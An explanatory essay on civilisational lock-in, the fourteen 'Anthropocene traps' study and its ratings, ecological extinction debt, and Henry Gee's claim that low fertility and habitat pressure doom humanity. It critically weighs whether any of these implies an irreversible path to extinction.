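QWERTY arguably meets the condition of path-dependence, but nobody expects it to matter in a million years. The urn meets the conditions of path-dependence and persistence, but it has predictable value only if someone cares about the colour of the balls. MacAskill thinks the framers of the US Constitution may turn out to have met all three conditions. Their liberal values have lasted for over 250 years in a modified form, and a future world order might be built on them.

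### How a temporary hold could become permanent

Almost everything in history has changed, which seems to count against lock-in on this scale. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always ends up in one slot. This comparison supports lock-in only if something also slows civilisation down, and he argues that the main causes of change may disappear. In the past, people who wanted to control the future died, their successors held different values, rivals invaded, and new inventions upset the existing order. He thinks technology could remove these obstacles to lock-in, partly through institutions that AI systems enforce.

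Past failures show how strong the obstacles to lock-in have been. Finnveden and colleagues mention Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire, which fell to Spanish invaders and their local allies after about a century. It is less clear how much rulers' deaths matter. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China, but they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg estimating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

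A regime need not solve all these problems at once. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for only 10 years, but uses that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the danger to the regime declines. If the regime has a 10% chance of falling in each of these ever longer periods, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten of them, or 10,230 years, but it will eventually fall. If the chance halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the regime has an 81% chance of never falling. Any danger that stayed constant, however small, would eventually bring it down.

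The evidence that any society could become so stable is still mostly theoretical. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, wrote in *Weak point in "most important century"* that lock-in was one of the weakest parts of his argument and that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy."

### Lock-in and irreversibility

People could escape some forms of lock-in at any time. The islanders could all switch to driving on the other side of the road on an agreed morning, and anyone could balance the urn with 70 red balls by adding 40 blue ones. Such a state lasts because nobody has both the means and the motive to change it. An outsider, a new government or a cheaper technology might change that.

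Conversely, an irreversible event may lock in very little. If someone burns the only copy of a bad poem, the poem is gone for good, but the future is otherwise as open as before. Many species losses are similar, though losing a species that many others depend on may narrow the future considerably.

Lock-in can also be good. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want to make basic human rights permanent, or to ban forever any weapon that could bring down civilisation. Such a ban would narrow the range of possible futures and make extinction less likely. They also see a case for institutions that can be changed only through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Some stability may even be necessary to prevent a worse lock-in later.

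Extinction is the extreme case of both irreversibility and lock-in. Nobody would be left to reverse it, and nothing about what people will do would remain uncertain. It would lock in the absence of human beings, but it would leave open whether the Earth or its surroundings would ever have a civilisation again. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would evolve high intelligence and build a civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50%. These are his personal estimates, with little evidence behind them.

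## Dead ends and the fourteen Anthropocene traps

Harmful lock-in can begin with a behaviour that used to work. Seabirds find food by cues that once came mostly from plankton and other prey. Floating plastic now gives off similar cues, so some birds eat it, sometimes fatally. Biologists call this an evolutionary trap, in which an animal prefers a behaviour that lowers its success in surviving and reproducing. Other examples are insects that fly to electric lights and island animals that do not flee from introduced predators.

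A population in a trap need not die out. Ecologists distinguish severe traps, in which animals prefer the harmful option, from equal-preference traps, in which they choose it as readily as the good one. For example, a bird species might nest in either a meadow or a hayfield, where mowers destroy many nests. For each bird in the meadow there are on average 1.3 birds the next year, and for each bird in the hayfield 0.8. If half the birds choose each place, the population grows by 5% a year, so someone who only counted birds would not notice the trap. If 80% choose the hayfield, the population shrinks by 10% a year, and 1,000 birds fall to less than one in 66 years. Even then the birds might escape, because some animals learn to avoid a trap or evolve out of it.

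### From fitness to well-being

Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of the polycrisis*, asked whether industrial society as a whole could be in a trap. Nearly all of the 13 authors work at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, an institute that studies how societies and ecosystems affect each other. A polycrisis is a set of global crises that make one another worse, and the Anthropocene is the proposed geological epoch in which people have become a main cause of change on Earth.

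The authors define an Anthropocene trap as a phenomenon of global society that spans at least several continents and makes one or more human practices harmful to the people who follow them. Fitness is an awkward measure of that harm because people change their habits through culture and pursue goals other than having children. They therefore use well-being, which ranges from basic needs such as food and sanitation to life satisfaction, and also consider the institutions, infrastructure and ecosystems on which it depends. They call this a pragmatic choice and do not try to settle how biologists should define fitness for a cultural species.

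The choice affects what we can infer about extinction from a trap. A severe trap in animals reduces survival or reproduction, so it can push a population towards extinction. A trap that reduces well-being may only leave people less content. Well-being includes survival, so the definition covers deadly traps, but it does not distinguish them from non-deadly ones.

A phenomenon had to meet three criteria to be listed as a trap. It had to have grown out of something that was useful at first. It had to show signs of harming well-being globally, or be hypothesised to do so in the future. It also had to have a trapping mechanism, which makes the harm harder to escape once it is active.

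The QWERTY keyboard comes close to meeting all three criteria, though nobody expects it to cause deaths. It suited early typewriters and stayed in use because learning a new layout takes effort. A large asteroid could kill everyone, but it would not qualify because it did not grow out of a useful human practice. The criteria also do not require irreversibility, since something can become harder to escape and still be fairly easy to escape.

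### How a trap closes

The authors divide a trap's development into four phases (initiation, scaling, masking and trapping) and illustrate them with antibiotic resistance. Globaia's *The Anthropocene Traps*, a popular guide to the study, adds some dates.

1. **Initiation.** Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, and doctors gained a cure for infections that had often been fatal.
2. **Scaling.** Doctors and farmers used one class of drugs after another, and hospitals and livestock farms came to depend on them.
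3. **Masking.** People took antibiotics for granted while resistant bacteria spread between countries, and poor monitoring delayed the response.
4. **Trapping.** Modern medicine now depends on drugs whose use encourages resistance. Some bacteria may become resistant to every available drug, which the authors regard as a potential tipping point.

Antibiotic resistance has already caused more than a million extra deaths, according to research cited by Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues. But even the complete loss of antibiotics would not by itself threaten the species. About 2 billion people were living without penicillin when Fleming discovered it. Losing the drugs would make childbirth, surgery and minor wounds much more dangerous, and this disaster could be permanent without causing extinction.

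Resistance also differs from the systems with two resting states that scientists use to model hysteresis. Bacteria keep adapting to new drugs, so resistance is not settling at any level, but the arms race between drugs and bacteria persists. The authors suggest that many Anthropocene traps are better described as stable trajectories than as stable states. For a similar reason, MacAskill rejected definitions of lock-in that require a society to stay the same.

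They identify five mechanisms that can close a trap:

- **Constraints.** A system lacks the variety it needs to adapt. If most farmers grow the same few crops, for example, they have few alternatives when a disease attacks one of them.
- **Tipping points.** A system crosses a threshold, and hysteresis then keeps it in its new state. Delays make this more likely, because the damage may appear only after the threshold has passed.
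- **Conflict.** Each country or company pursues its own interest, and they cannot agree on a change that would leave all of them better off.
- **Permanence.** People record technical knowledge and pass it on, so a technology rarely disappears once somebody has invented it.
- **Scale mismatch.** The people who cause a harm are far from it in space or time. Shoppers do not see the forest that a farmer cleared to grow their food, and people born after the forest has gone may not know what they have lost.

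These mechanisms differ in how hard they are to reverse. A melted ice sheet may be physically impossible to restore within any period governments plan for. Constraints, conflicts and scale mismatches often last because nobody is willing or able to organise a change, so new laws or a new agreement could end some of them. The authors describe scale mismatches as irreversible in a "softer" sense, though they think the effects could be just as serious. With permanence, the knowledge lasts, but governments can still dismantle warheads even if physicists will always know how to build them.

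### How the authors drew up the list

The work took place at the Stockholm Resilience Centre between 2020 and 2022. The organisers first asked employees which processes were shaping the Anthropocene, and 28 people named 61 processes. Participants then attended four seminars, with 12 speakers in all, to reach a shared understanding of evolution. Ten people, all of whom co-wrote the study, proposed traps in writing.

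Two half-day workshops turned the proposals into a list. At one, eight of the ten merged similar suggestions and looked for gaps. The other had 14 participants, including some who had proposed no traps and came to scrutinise the proposals. The 14 agreed on the criteria, the final list and a general model of how traps develop. Three of the authors then rated each trap, using data, published research and their own judgement, with advice from the rest of the group.

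Many of the traps are too broad to measure, so the raters chose a narrower indicator for each. The table gives their results. The authors call traps 1 to 5 global, 6 to 10 technological and 11 to 14 structural. In the phase column, 2 is scaling, 3 is masking and 4 is trapping.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Indicator | Mechanism | Phase | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simplification | Specialised systems become vulnerable to shocks | Farming and other production ecosystems | Constraints | 4 | Growing |
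| 2. Growth-for-growth | Institutions pursue growth at the cost of well-being | Gap between growth and well-being | Constraints, conflict | 4 | Growing |
| 3. Overshoot | Material growth pushes the Earth past tipping points | Climate change | Tipping point | 4 | Growing |
| 4. Division | Unstable global cooperation gives way to conflict | International conflicts | Conflict | 3–4 | Mixed |
| 5. Contagion | Global connections spread diseases and other shocks | Pandemics | Constraints | 4 | Growing |
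| 6. Infrastructure lock-in | Expensive infrastructure becomes harmful but stays in use | Fossil fuel infrastructure | Constraints | 3–4 | Mixed |
| 7. Chemical pollution | Complex or long-lasting compounds harm people and ecosystems | Shortfall in safety assessment | Permanence, tipping point | 4 | Mixed |
| 8. Existential technology | Arms races produce weapons of mass destruction | Nuclear weapons | Permanence | 4 | Mixed |
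| 9. Technological autonomy | Automated systems stop serving human needs | AI and robotics | Permanence | 2–3 | Growing |
| 10. Dis- and misinformation | Digital media spread falsehoods and destabilise democracies | Post-truth politics | Permanence, conflict | 3–4 | Growing |
| 11. Short-termism | People favour immediate benefits over lasting ones | Focus on short-term growth | Scale mismatch | 4 | Growing |
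| 12. Overconsumption | Consumers live far from the damage that production causes | Material and ecological footprints | Scale mismatch | 4 | Growing |
| 13. Biosphere disconnect | City dwellers lose sight of the ecosystems they need | Ignorance of the biosphere | Scale mismatch | 3–4 | Growing |
| 14. Local social capital loss | Online contact weakens local ties | Polarisation on social media | Scale mismatch | 2–3 | Growing |

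The grouping reflects three explanations of how traps arise. The global traps come from multi-level selection, in which groups whose members cooperate well tend to outcompete other groups, so societies grow larger. Larger societies specialise, become more productive and need more resources, which they get by fighting or by cooperating with one another. Cooperation is less stable at the global level because humanity as a whole has no rival group to compete with.

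The technology traps arise because people tend to solve problems with inventions, which cause new problems and lead to more inventions. The structural traps are by-products of rapid change and global trade, which separate people from the consequences of their actions.

### How much the ratings show

Twelve of the 14 traps could be in the trapping phase. The raters placed eight fully in it and four between masking and trapping. Ten traps are growing, and the other four show mixed trends.

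The authors say only that the 12 "could be" that far advanced. GEDB, a programme at the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences where several of them work, later published a summary, *Evolutionary traps for humanity* (2024), which says that the 12 *are* in an advanced state.

The proportion of 12 out of 14 is also less alarming than it looks, because the list does not include every trap. Researchers who study environmental crises proposed the candidates, and a trap is easiest to recognise once its effects have begun to show. Such a list would probably contain many advanced traps even if most traps were at an early stage.

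The four-phase model has had no independent test. The authors developed it from these 14 traps and then used it to rate the same 14. The raters had also worked together and taken part in the same discussions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

Some ratings depend heavily on the choice of indicator. The number of countries with nuclear weapons has risen slightly this century and some governments have abandoned disarmament treaties, but the number of warheads has fallen. The existential technology trap therefore appears to be growing if measured by countries and shrinking if measured by warheads. Chemical pollution is similar, since many older forms have declined while new ones have increased.

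The underlying evidence also varies. For overshoot, it includes temperature records and estimates of how much warming past emissions have already committed the world to. For contagion, the authors find some signs that new infectious diseases have become more frequent, but acknowledge that better monitoring may explain part of the increase. For the loss of local social capital, they cite a correlation between polarisation and social media use in many countries, which does not establish causation.

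The article also gives an average phase of 3.67 and a minimum of 1, but in the table the average is 3.64 if a rating such as 3–4 counts as 3.5, and no trap is rated below 2. The error hardly matters, because an average of phases has no clear meaning. Nobody has shown that the step from masking to trapping is as large as the step from initiation to scaling.

The authors describe the assessment as a first step and invite others to scrutinise it. They also accept that people have always risked falling into traps and may sometimes be unable to avoid them.

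### Traps that worsen other traps

Each of the 14 traps could affect the 13 others, which makes 182 possible effects. The three raters scored each on a five-point scale from dampening to amplifying and found that 87, or 48%, were not neutral.

The published article counts 83 amplifying effects and 6 dampening ones, but it gives their shares as 95% and 5%, which would fit 83 and 4. The most likely counts are 81 and 6, which fit both the abstract's figures of 45% and 3% of all 182 pairs and the 93% and 7% that Globaia reports. On any of these counts, more than nine in ten of the effects make another trap worse.

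Whether the traps will drive each other out of control depends on how strong their effects are, which the scale does not measure. It records only the direction of an effect and how confident the raters were about it. Its middle point covers both neutral and uncertain effects, so some of the other 95 pairs may also interact.

A simple calculation shows why strength matters. On the raters' figures, the average trap receives amplification from about six others. Let every trap have a severity of 1 on its own, and let each of six other traps add a fraction *a* of its own severity. If all the traps end up equally severe, their severity *x* satisfies

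*x* = 1 + 6*ax*, so *x* = 1/(1 − 6*a*).

With *a* = 0.02, the interactions make each trap 14% more severe. With *a* = 0.1, they make it two and a half times as severe, and with *a* = 0.15, ten times. At *a* = 1/6 and above, the severity grows without limit. The same 81 amplifying effects could therefore make the traps slightly worse or lead to a runaway crisis, depending on the value of *a*.

Division, short-termism, overconsumption and technological autonomy each amplify eight other traps, more than any of the remaining traps do. The authors infer that progress on a couple of traps could relieve several others. The amount of relief would also depend on how strongly the traps amplify one another, which nobody has measured.

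### Could the traps end humanity?

The Stockholm Resilience Centre's press release, reposted as *New research maps 14 potential evolutionary dead ends for humanity* (2023), introduced the more dramatic term "dead ends". Fox Business' *Researchers identify 14 ‘evolutionary traps’ that could end humanity* went further, reporting that the traps could "spell the end of humanity" if people failed to deal with them.

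A "dead end" may or may not be reversible. Biologists sometimes use the term for a lineage that dies out without leaving descendants, but a driver can back out of a dead-end street. GEDB uses the phrase for what initially successful innovations can lead to. It has a section headed "Humanity is not doomed" and quotes the lead author, Peter Søgaard Jørgensen, as saying that people can "break out of dead ends".

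The ratings do not support the headline. On the four rungs, a trap in the trapping phase is underway and hard to stop, but this does not mean that any particular outcome is committed, let alone past a point of no return. The raters also considered lower well-being as the outcome. Anyone arguing that a trap leads to extinction would have to explain why the harm would keep growing, why it would reach every population, and why no group of survivors could adapt.

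Existential technology is the trap most directly connected with extinction. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues define it partly as a species' capacity to exterminate itself, and they suggest that it may be among the most irreversible of the 14 traps. So far, though, its catastrophic effects have been mainly local.

Permanence does make nuclear war more likely in the long run. If the chance of such a war were 0.5% every year, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would be 39% over a century and more than 99% over a thousand years. But this is the probability of a catastrophe, and the last step of the nuclear pathway, from catastrophe to extinction, still lacks evidence. Governments could also lower the yearly chance by keeping fewer weapons or making accidental launches less likely.

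Technological autonomy is the other obvious candidate. Ord attributes more existential risk to AI than to any other cause, yet the raters judged this trap to be one of the two least advanced. Their ratings were made by 2023, and AI has developed rapidly since. Even so, the low rating shows that a trap's phase is a poor guide to how deadly it might be. Overconsumption has the highest phase rating, but nobody has set out a convincing route from it to human extinction.

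Contagion, overshoot and chemical pollution can all kill people on a large scale, though ÓhÉigeartaigh's survey found no convincing direct route to extinction from natural pandemics or pollution. Much of the harm documented in the Anthropocene traps paper is serious but not a sign that the species is dying out. It includes rising food insecurity and undernourishment in poorer countries, the suffering caused by financial crises, deaths from polluted air, and the deaths of people who refused vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic.

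The remaining traps are more plausible as contributors to an extinction than as its cause. Short-termism, division and misinformation could each stop governments from responding to an engineered disease or a dangerous AI system. In the sequence that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, they would raise the probability that intervention fails. This is a good reason to take them seriously, but their effect depends on the danger to which governments have to respond, and short-termism cannot cause extinction without another threat.

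There is also some evidence on how growing too fast harms societies. *Evolution and sustainability* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Weinberger and Waring, 2024), the introduction to the journal issue in which the study appeared, summarises several papers on population growth. In a mathematical model by Efferson and colleagues, improving technology produces cycles of very rapid growth and collapse. Gayo and colleagues found that farming populations in the Atacama Desert over the last 2,000 years tended to shrink during drought and war and grow during peace.

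In both cases, growth could resume after a decline, which counts against treating overexpansion as an irreversible path to extinction. But this is limited evidence about a global society, which has no neighbours to send help or resettle the land.

### Ways out

The authors think that escape depends on "evolvability", people's ability to change their societies deliberately. They say this requires five capacities: recognising traps, measuring and foreseeing change, reorganising institutions, preparing for surprises and resolving conflicts. Any solution may start a new trap. For example, they warn that cooling the climate with technology could worsen the technology traps.

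*Navigating the polycrisis*, a follow-up by Søgaard Jørgensen and other colleagues, compares the 14 traps with 23 capacities that earlier researchers had proposed for adapting or transforming societies. Ten of the traps have features that challenge 17 of the capacities, while 10 of the capacities could help prevent traps from forming or advancing. Many of the traps and capacities affect each other. For instance, misinformation makes it harder for people to learn from their mistakes, though being good at learning also makes people harder to mislead.

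The follow-up takes the 2023 list as given, so it does not test whether the 14 traps are the right ones. According to Globaia, it reveals two gaps, since only one of the 23 capacities directly addresses technological autonomy and none directly addresses overshoot. Specific measures could still help with both, even if they match none of these general capacities. For example, cutting emissions would slow climate change, and regulators can restrict automated systems.

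## Extinction debt and the point of no return

Measures against a trap help only if they are taken in time. Ecologists have found that habitat loss can doom a species while it is still common, and that its last members may die many generations later. They call these delayed extinctions an extinction debt. The science writer Henry Gee argues that humans already have such a debt.

### How a common species can be doomed

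Tilman, May and colleagues (1994), in *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt*, used a mathematical model of species that share a patchy habitat. The best competitor takes over any site it reaches, but it spreads slowly, which leaves room for weaker species that spread faster. Let *p* be the share of all sites that the best competitor occupies and *D* the share that people have destroyed. Then

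d*p*/d*t* = *cp*(1 − *D* − *p*) − *mp*,

where *c* is the rate at which each occupied site seeds others and *m* is the rate at which the species dies out on the sites it holds.

A slow-growing tree might have *m* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.025 a year (invented numbers). A stand then lasts 50 years on average and would found 1.25 new stands in that time if every other site were open. In an undisturbed forest, the tree settles at 20% of the sites. If loggers then clear a quarter of all sites at random and stop for good, each stand can found at most 0.94 new ones before it dies, so the tree cannot replace itself. It still occupies 10% of the sites after a century and 1.4% after a thousand years, but it keeps declining.

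Being common therefore does not protect a species from extinction. The best competitors die out first because they spread most slowly, and weaker ones follow as more habitat is destroyed. Clearing a given amount of land also causes more extinctions where the habitat is already fragmented.

The tree is committed to extinction but not past the point of no return, because it would survive if foresters restored enough sites to bring the destroyed share below 20%.

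### How ecologists find a debt

A debt is hard to observe because the doomed species are still there. One method is to check whether the number of species in a habitat fits the habitat's present or past size. Krauss, Bommarco and colleagues (2010), in *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels*, did this for 147 grasslands in Estonia, Finland, Germany, Spain and Sweden. They measured each grassland on recent aerial photographs and on ones from about 40 years earlier, then counted the plant and butterfly species that depend on such grassland.

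Past habitat area predicted the number of plant species better than present area did, which suggests that some of the plant species remain from when the habitat was larger and can't last in the smaller one. For butterflies, present area was the best predictor. Butterflies live much shorter lives than most grassland plants, so most of the species that the smaller habitat couldn't support had probably already disappeared. The evidence for the plants is indirect, and when Krauss and colleagues analysed each country separately, they found only a weak sign of an extinction debt in Germany and none in the other countries.

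*Extinction debt in calcareous grasslands* (2011) used this method in Belgium and also compared fragmented patches with stable ones. If a shrunken patch holds more species than a stable patch of the same size, the surplus is probably extinction debt. Old species counts would be better evidence, but they are rare. *Changes in plant species richness and population performance* found that grasslands in northern Estonia had lost almost 30% of their specialist plant species after a century of shrinking.

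The delay between habitat loss and extinction varies greatly. Vellend, Verheyen and colleagues (2006), in *Extinction Debt of Forest Plants Persists for More than a Century*, found that forest plants can carry an extinction debt for more than a century after the forest is cleared. Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups*, combined 385 observations from 43 studies to estimate how long it takes for half of the species in an extinction debt to disappear. For tropical birds in a 10 km² habitat fragment, they estimated 351 years, although the first species disappears in less than ten. They see the delay as a chance to restore the habitat before species start to die out.

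Most of this evidence concerns local losses. A plant that disappears from one meadow may survive in another, so an extinction debt in one meadow doesn't show that the whole species is doomed.

### Gee's argument

Henry Gee, a palaeontologist and an editor at *Nature*, applied the idea of extinction debt to humans in a 2021 *Scientific American* article, "Humans Are Doomed to Go Extinct". He argued that *Homo sapiens* might already be "a dead species walking", because people vary little genetically, their fertility is falling and they are using up the habitat they dominate, which now covers the whole planet.

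In *How Humanity Can Change Course From Inevitable Extinction*, a summary of his 2025 book *The Decline and Fall of the Human Empire*, he expects extinction within perhaps 10,000 years unless people settle in space, which he thinks they must do within the next 200. The summary gives no calculation for the 10,000 years. A review, Open Forum's *End of the species* (2025), attributes the book's similar figure of 8,000 to 12,000 years to statistical analyses.

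Gee's idea of a debt is also stronger than the ecologists'. He writes that a species reaches a time when extinction is inevitable "no matter what they might do to avert it", whereas Halley and colleagues think restoring habitat can prevent the losses.

**Low genetic variation.** According to Gee, a single troupe of wild chimpanzees in West Africa has more genetic variation than all of humanity, because the number of our ancestors fell to a few thousand several times. He infers that humans are unusually prone to disease. But people with this low variation settled most of the Earth and grew to 8 billion. Publishers Weekly, which calls Gee's book *The Decline and Fall of the Human Empire* an "unpersuasive warning", mentions that he compares humans with the Neanderthals. They had even less variation and lost the competition for resources to *Homo sapiens*, but humans have no such rival today.

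Humans are also unlikely to lose much of their genetic variation. In the standard model of population genetics, a population loses a fraction 1/(2*N*) of its variation to chance each generation, where *N* is the number of people who breed. With *N* = 10,000, a population would take about 13,900 generations, or more than 400,000 years, to lose half its variation, even if no new mutations arose. In a population of billions, the loss is negligible. Low variation could make an epidemic worse, but it doesn't make a population shrink year after year.

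**Pressure on habitat and resources.** Gee notes that people use up to 40% of what plants produce and that humans and their domestic animals make up 96% of all mammals by mass. These figures show how much habitat humans have taken over, whereas the tree in the model dies out because it has lost habitat and spreads too slowly to make up for it. A forest turned into fields can usually feed more people. They could still ruin the fields, but a shrinking population weakens this part of Gee's argument, because he would need to show why the damage would continue with fewer people to feed.

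He also says that the world economy has been essentially static for 25 years, which he takes as a sign that people have exceeded the planet's limits. But the economists Geruso and Spears (2023) report in *With a Whimper* that average living standards rose enormously over the same decades in which fertility fell.

The premise that fertility is falling has much better support, although Gee overstates it. He wrote in 2021 that the birth rate in most countries was well below the death rate. Worldwide, births still exceed deaths, and according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, only one person in four lives in a country whose population has already peaked. In more than half of all countries, however, fertility is below the 2.1 births per woman needed to replace each generation.

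The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80% chance that the world's population will peak this century, with a central projection of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, in a paper covered in August 2026 by Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. They estimate that world fertility in 2026 is at most 2.19 births per woman, while replacement requires 2.20 because many children in poorer countries still die young. They acknowledge that such a small gap could be a measurement error.

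### From 8.2 billion to 10,000

Gee treats a shrinking population as a step towards extinction, and simple arithmetic shows how long that step would take. If women have 1.5 children on average and replacement is 2.1, each generation is 1.5/2.1, or about 0.71, times as large as the last. After *k* generations, 8.2 billion people become

8.2 billion × (1.5/2.1)<sup>*k*</sup>.

The table assumes 30 years per generation and ignores the age structure of the population.

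| Generations | Years | People |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.2 billion |
| 5 | 150 | 1.5 billion |
| 10 | 300 | 280 million |
| 20 | 600 | 9.8 million |
| 30 | 900 | 340,000 |
| 40 | 1,200 | 12,000 |

The population falls to 10,000 after about 40 generations, or about 1,200 years. At 1.8 children per woman it would take about 2,600 years, and at 1.0 about 550 years.

The same arithmetic applies to the tree, since each stand establishes at most 0.94 new stands. But that number depends on how much forest remains, while the human replacement rate depends largely on how many children people have. If fertility returned to 2.1 children per woman after ten generations, the population would level off at around 280 million. If it rose to 3, the population would grow back to 8.2 billion slightly faster than it had shrunk.

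Fertility is therefore falling, but extinction is not locked in. If the cause stopped now and women everywhere averaged 2.1 children, the population would keep growing for a while, because so many young people have yet to become parents. Demographers call this population momentum. After a long period of low fertility it works the other way, and an elderly population keeps shrinking for some decades after fertility recovers. That further decline would resemble an extinction debt, but it would end once the age structure had adjusted.

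Spears and Geruso, whose 2025 book *After the Spike* is about depopulation, do not predict extinction either, because they think there is little chance that the decline would continue until the last couple. Spears told Life & Letters (2025) that by global depopulation they mean each generation being smaller than the one before. In *With a Whimper*, they follow the UN projection to 2100 and then assume that fertility in every country settles at the same low level. At 1.66 children per woman, the US rate in 2020, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. At 1.5, annual births would fall from around 140 million today to below 10 million by 2345.

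They worry that a small population would be easier to wipe out. In their example, an asteroid will kill everyone unless people pay a fixed cost to deflect it. At the same income per person, a 0.1% tax on 10 billion people raises twice as much as a 50% tax on 10 million. But they leave aside dangers that a larger population makes more likely, so the example does not show that a smaller population would be at greater risk overall. Large asteroids are also rare, and humans survived for most of their history with far fewer than 10 million people and no way to deflect one.

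### What could keep fertility low

Fertility would have to stay low for a very long time to cause extinction. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, conclude from past experience that persistently low fertility is likely. Their earlier chapter counts 27 countries with reliable data where women's average lifetime number of children fell below 1.9. It has not since risen above 2 in any of them. The chapter also cites a forecast by Raftery and Ševčíková that gives a 90% chance of world fertility staying below replacement until 2300.

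These records are strong evidence for the next few decades but much weaker for the next 40 generations. They cover only about one generation of mothers, women born from 1950 onwards who are past childbearing age. The 27 countries have also gone through many of the same changes, such as better contraception and longer education, so they are not 27 independent tests.

Fertility can stay low because whatever lowered it persists, or because low fertility itself discourages people from having children. Only the second would be self-reinforcing. Wolfgang Lutz and other demographers have proposed a "low fertility trap" of this kind, in which people's preferences, the culture and the economy adapt to small families. For example, children who grow up without siblings might want only one child themselves, and towns with few children might close their schools and playgrounds, making it harder to raise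 a child there. *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026) also examines how low fertility may spread between geographically or culturally close countries.

Calling this a trap would require evidence that these effects are strong enough to keep fertility down after the original causes have gone. Nobody has yet shown this, and Geruso and Spears say that nobody really knows why fertility has fallen almost everywhere. If people were losing the ability to have children, wanting more of them would not be enough to raise fertility, but Gee says only that falling sperm counts may be lowering birth rates.

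In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, Dave Karpf objects that Spears and Geruso dismiss the possibility that future generations will want larger families. Population decline could also end if groups that have many children became a growing share of the population. Whether this happens depends on how many of the children stay in the group. If women in a group have 3 children and 80% of the children stay, each generation is 3 × 0.8/2.1, or 1.14, times the size of the last. A million people would become about 200 million in 40 generations. If only 60% stayed, the group would shrink.

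In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022), Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues argue that high fertility passed from parents to children does not guarantee recovery. Geruso and Spears, two of those colleagues, add that high fertility used to mean 6 children per woman, now means 2.5 and may soon mean 1.8. At 2.5, a group would need to keep 84% of its children to maintain its size, and at 1.8 it would shrink even if all of them stayed.

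They also cite simulations by Warren in which a very fertile group takes about seven centuries to have a major effect on the world's population. That is too late to prevent the decline that worries Geruso and Spears, but early enough to prevent extinction in the 1,200-year example. Low fertility alone could end humanity only if every group, including those that do not yet exist, eventually failed to replace itself.

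Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term population projections*, find that the size at which the population eventually settles would depend on when fertility recovers. In the example above, a return to 2.1 children after five generations leaves 1.5 billion people, while a return after ten leaves 280 million. If fertility then stayed at 2.1, the difference would last indefinitely, but neither population would be heading for extinction.

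### What a claim of no return must show

Someone who claims that humanity has passed a point of no return has to identify a mechanism that carries the process all the way to extinction, explain why extinction has not happened yet, and show that every available response would fail, including those nobody has tried. The table applies these three requirements to the tree and to Gee's argument.

| What the claim must show | The tree in the cleared forest | Humanity, according to Gee |
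|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Each stand founds at most 0.94 others | Several pressures, but no model of how they would kill everyone |
| Delay | Stands live long, so the tree declines over many centuries | Up to about 10,000 years, with no calculation in his summary |
| Failure of every response | Not met: restoring enough sites would save the tree | Not met: he proposes space colonies, and fertility could rise |

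Gee calls the chances of settling space "very long odds", but even a small chance of escape means that extinction is not inevitable. His argument does give reasons to worry about a smaller and more fragile population. Claims that past warming has already made extinction inevitable must also show that no chance of escape remains.

Showing that every response would fail is usually the hardest part. Governments have had little success in raising fertility. Geruso and Spears note that Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Finland each spend twice the share of national income on family benefits that the United States does, yet in 2019 none of them had fertility much above the American rate, and Norway and Finland were well below it. In their 2026 article, they explain that such policies can raise births in a given year without greatly changing how many children women have over their lives. This shows that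 the policies governments have tried so far do not work well, but it does not show that nothing would work over the next thousand years.

People usually recognise a point of no return only afterwards, partly because a doomed population and a safe one can look alike for a long time. In the forest, the tree survives if more than 80% of the sites remain. If 81% remain, the tree occupies 11.8% of the sites after a century and 3.7% after a thousand years, and eventually levels off at 1%. If 79% remain, the figures are 11.1% and 2.7%, and the tree eventually disappears. An ecologist who only counted trees could not tell which population was doomed. She would need to measure how fast the trees spread and die, and a small error in either rate could reverse her prediction.

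Even good measurements would not show whether foresters will later restore the missing sites. One successful rescue would prove that the tree had not passed a point of no return, but a failed one would show only that this attempt did not work.

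## Whether humanity would recover from a collapse

A disaster could kill most people without making extinction inevitable, because the survivors might feed themselves, have children and rebuild. It is a pathway to extinction only if that recovery also fails. Recoverability is the chance that humanity regains what a catastrophe destroyed, which takes more than staying alive. Survivors who farm and raise children have avoided extinction for now, even if they never build another power station. But if they never rebuild, the collapse may still be an existential catastrophe, and a later asteroid or epidemic may kill them because they no longer have the means to stop it.

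### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the route to extinction into three stages. A catastrophe has to start, it has to become global, and it then has to kill everyone or prevent a long-term recovery. People can stop it at each stage, by prevention, response or resilience. For a given danger, let *c* be the probability that it causes a catastrophe, *g* the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, and *e* the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. The probability of extinction from that danger is

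*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*.

Suppose an engineered virus has a 10% chance of causing an outbreak, an outbreak has a 20% chance of becoming a global catastrophe, and a global catastrophe has a 5% chance of ending in extinction. The table shows the effect of halving each factor in turn.

| Change | *c* | *g* | *e* | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Safer laboratories halve *c* | 5% | 20% | 5% | 0.05% |
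| Faster vaccines halve *g* | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Better shelters halve *e* | 10% | 20% | 2.5% | 0.05% |

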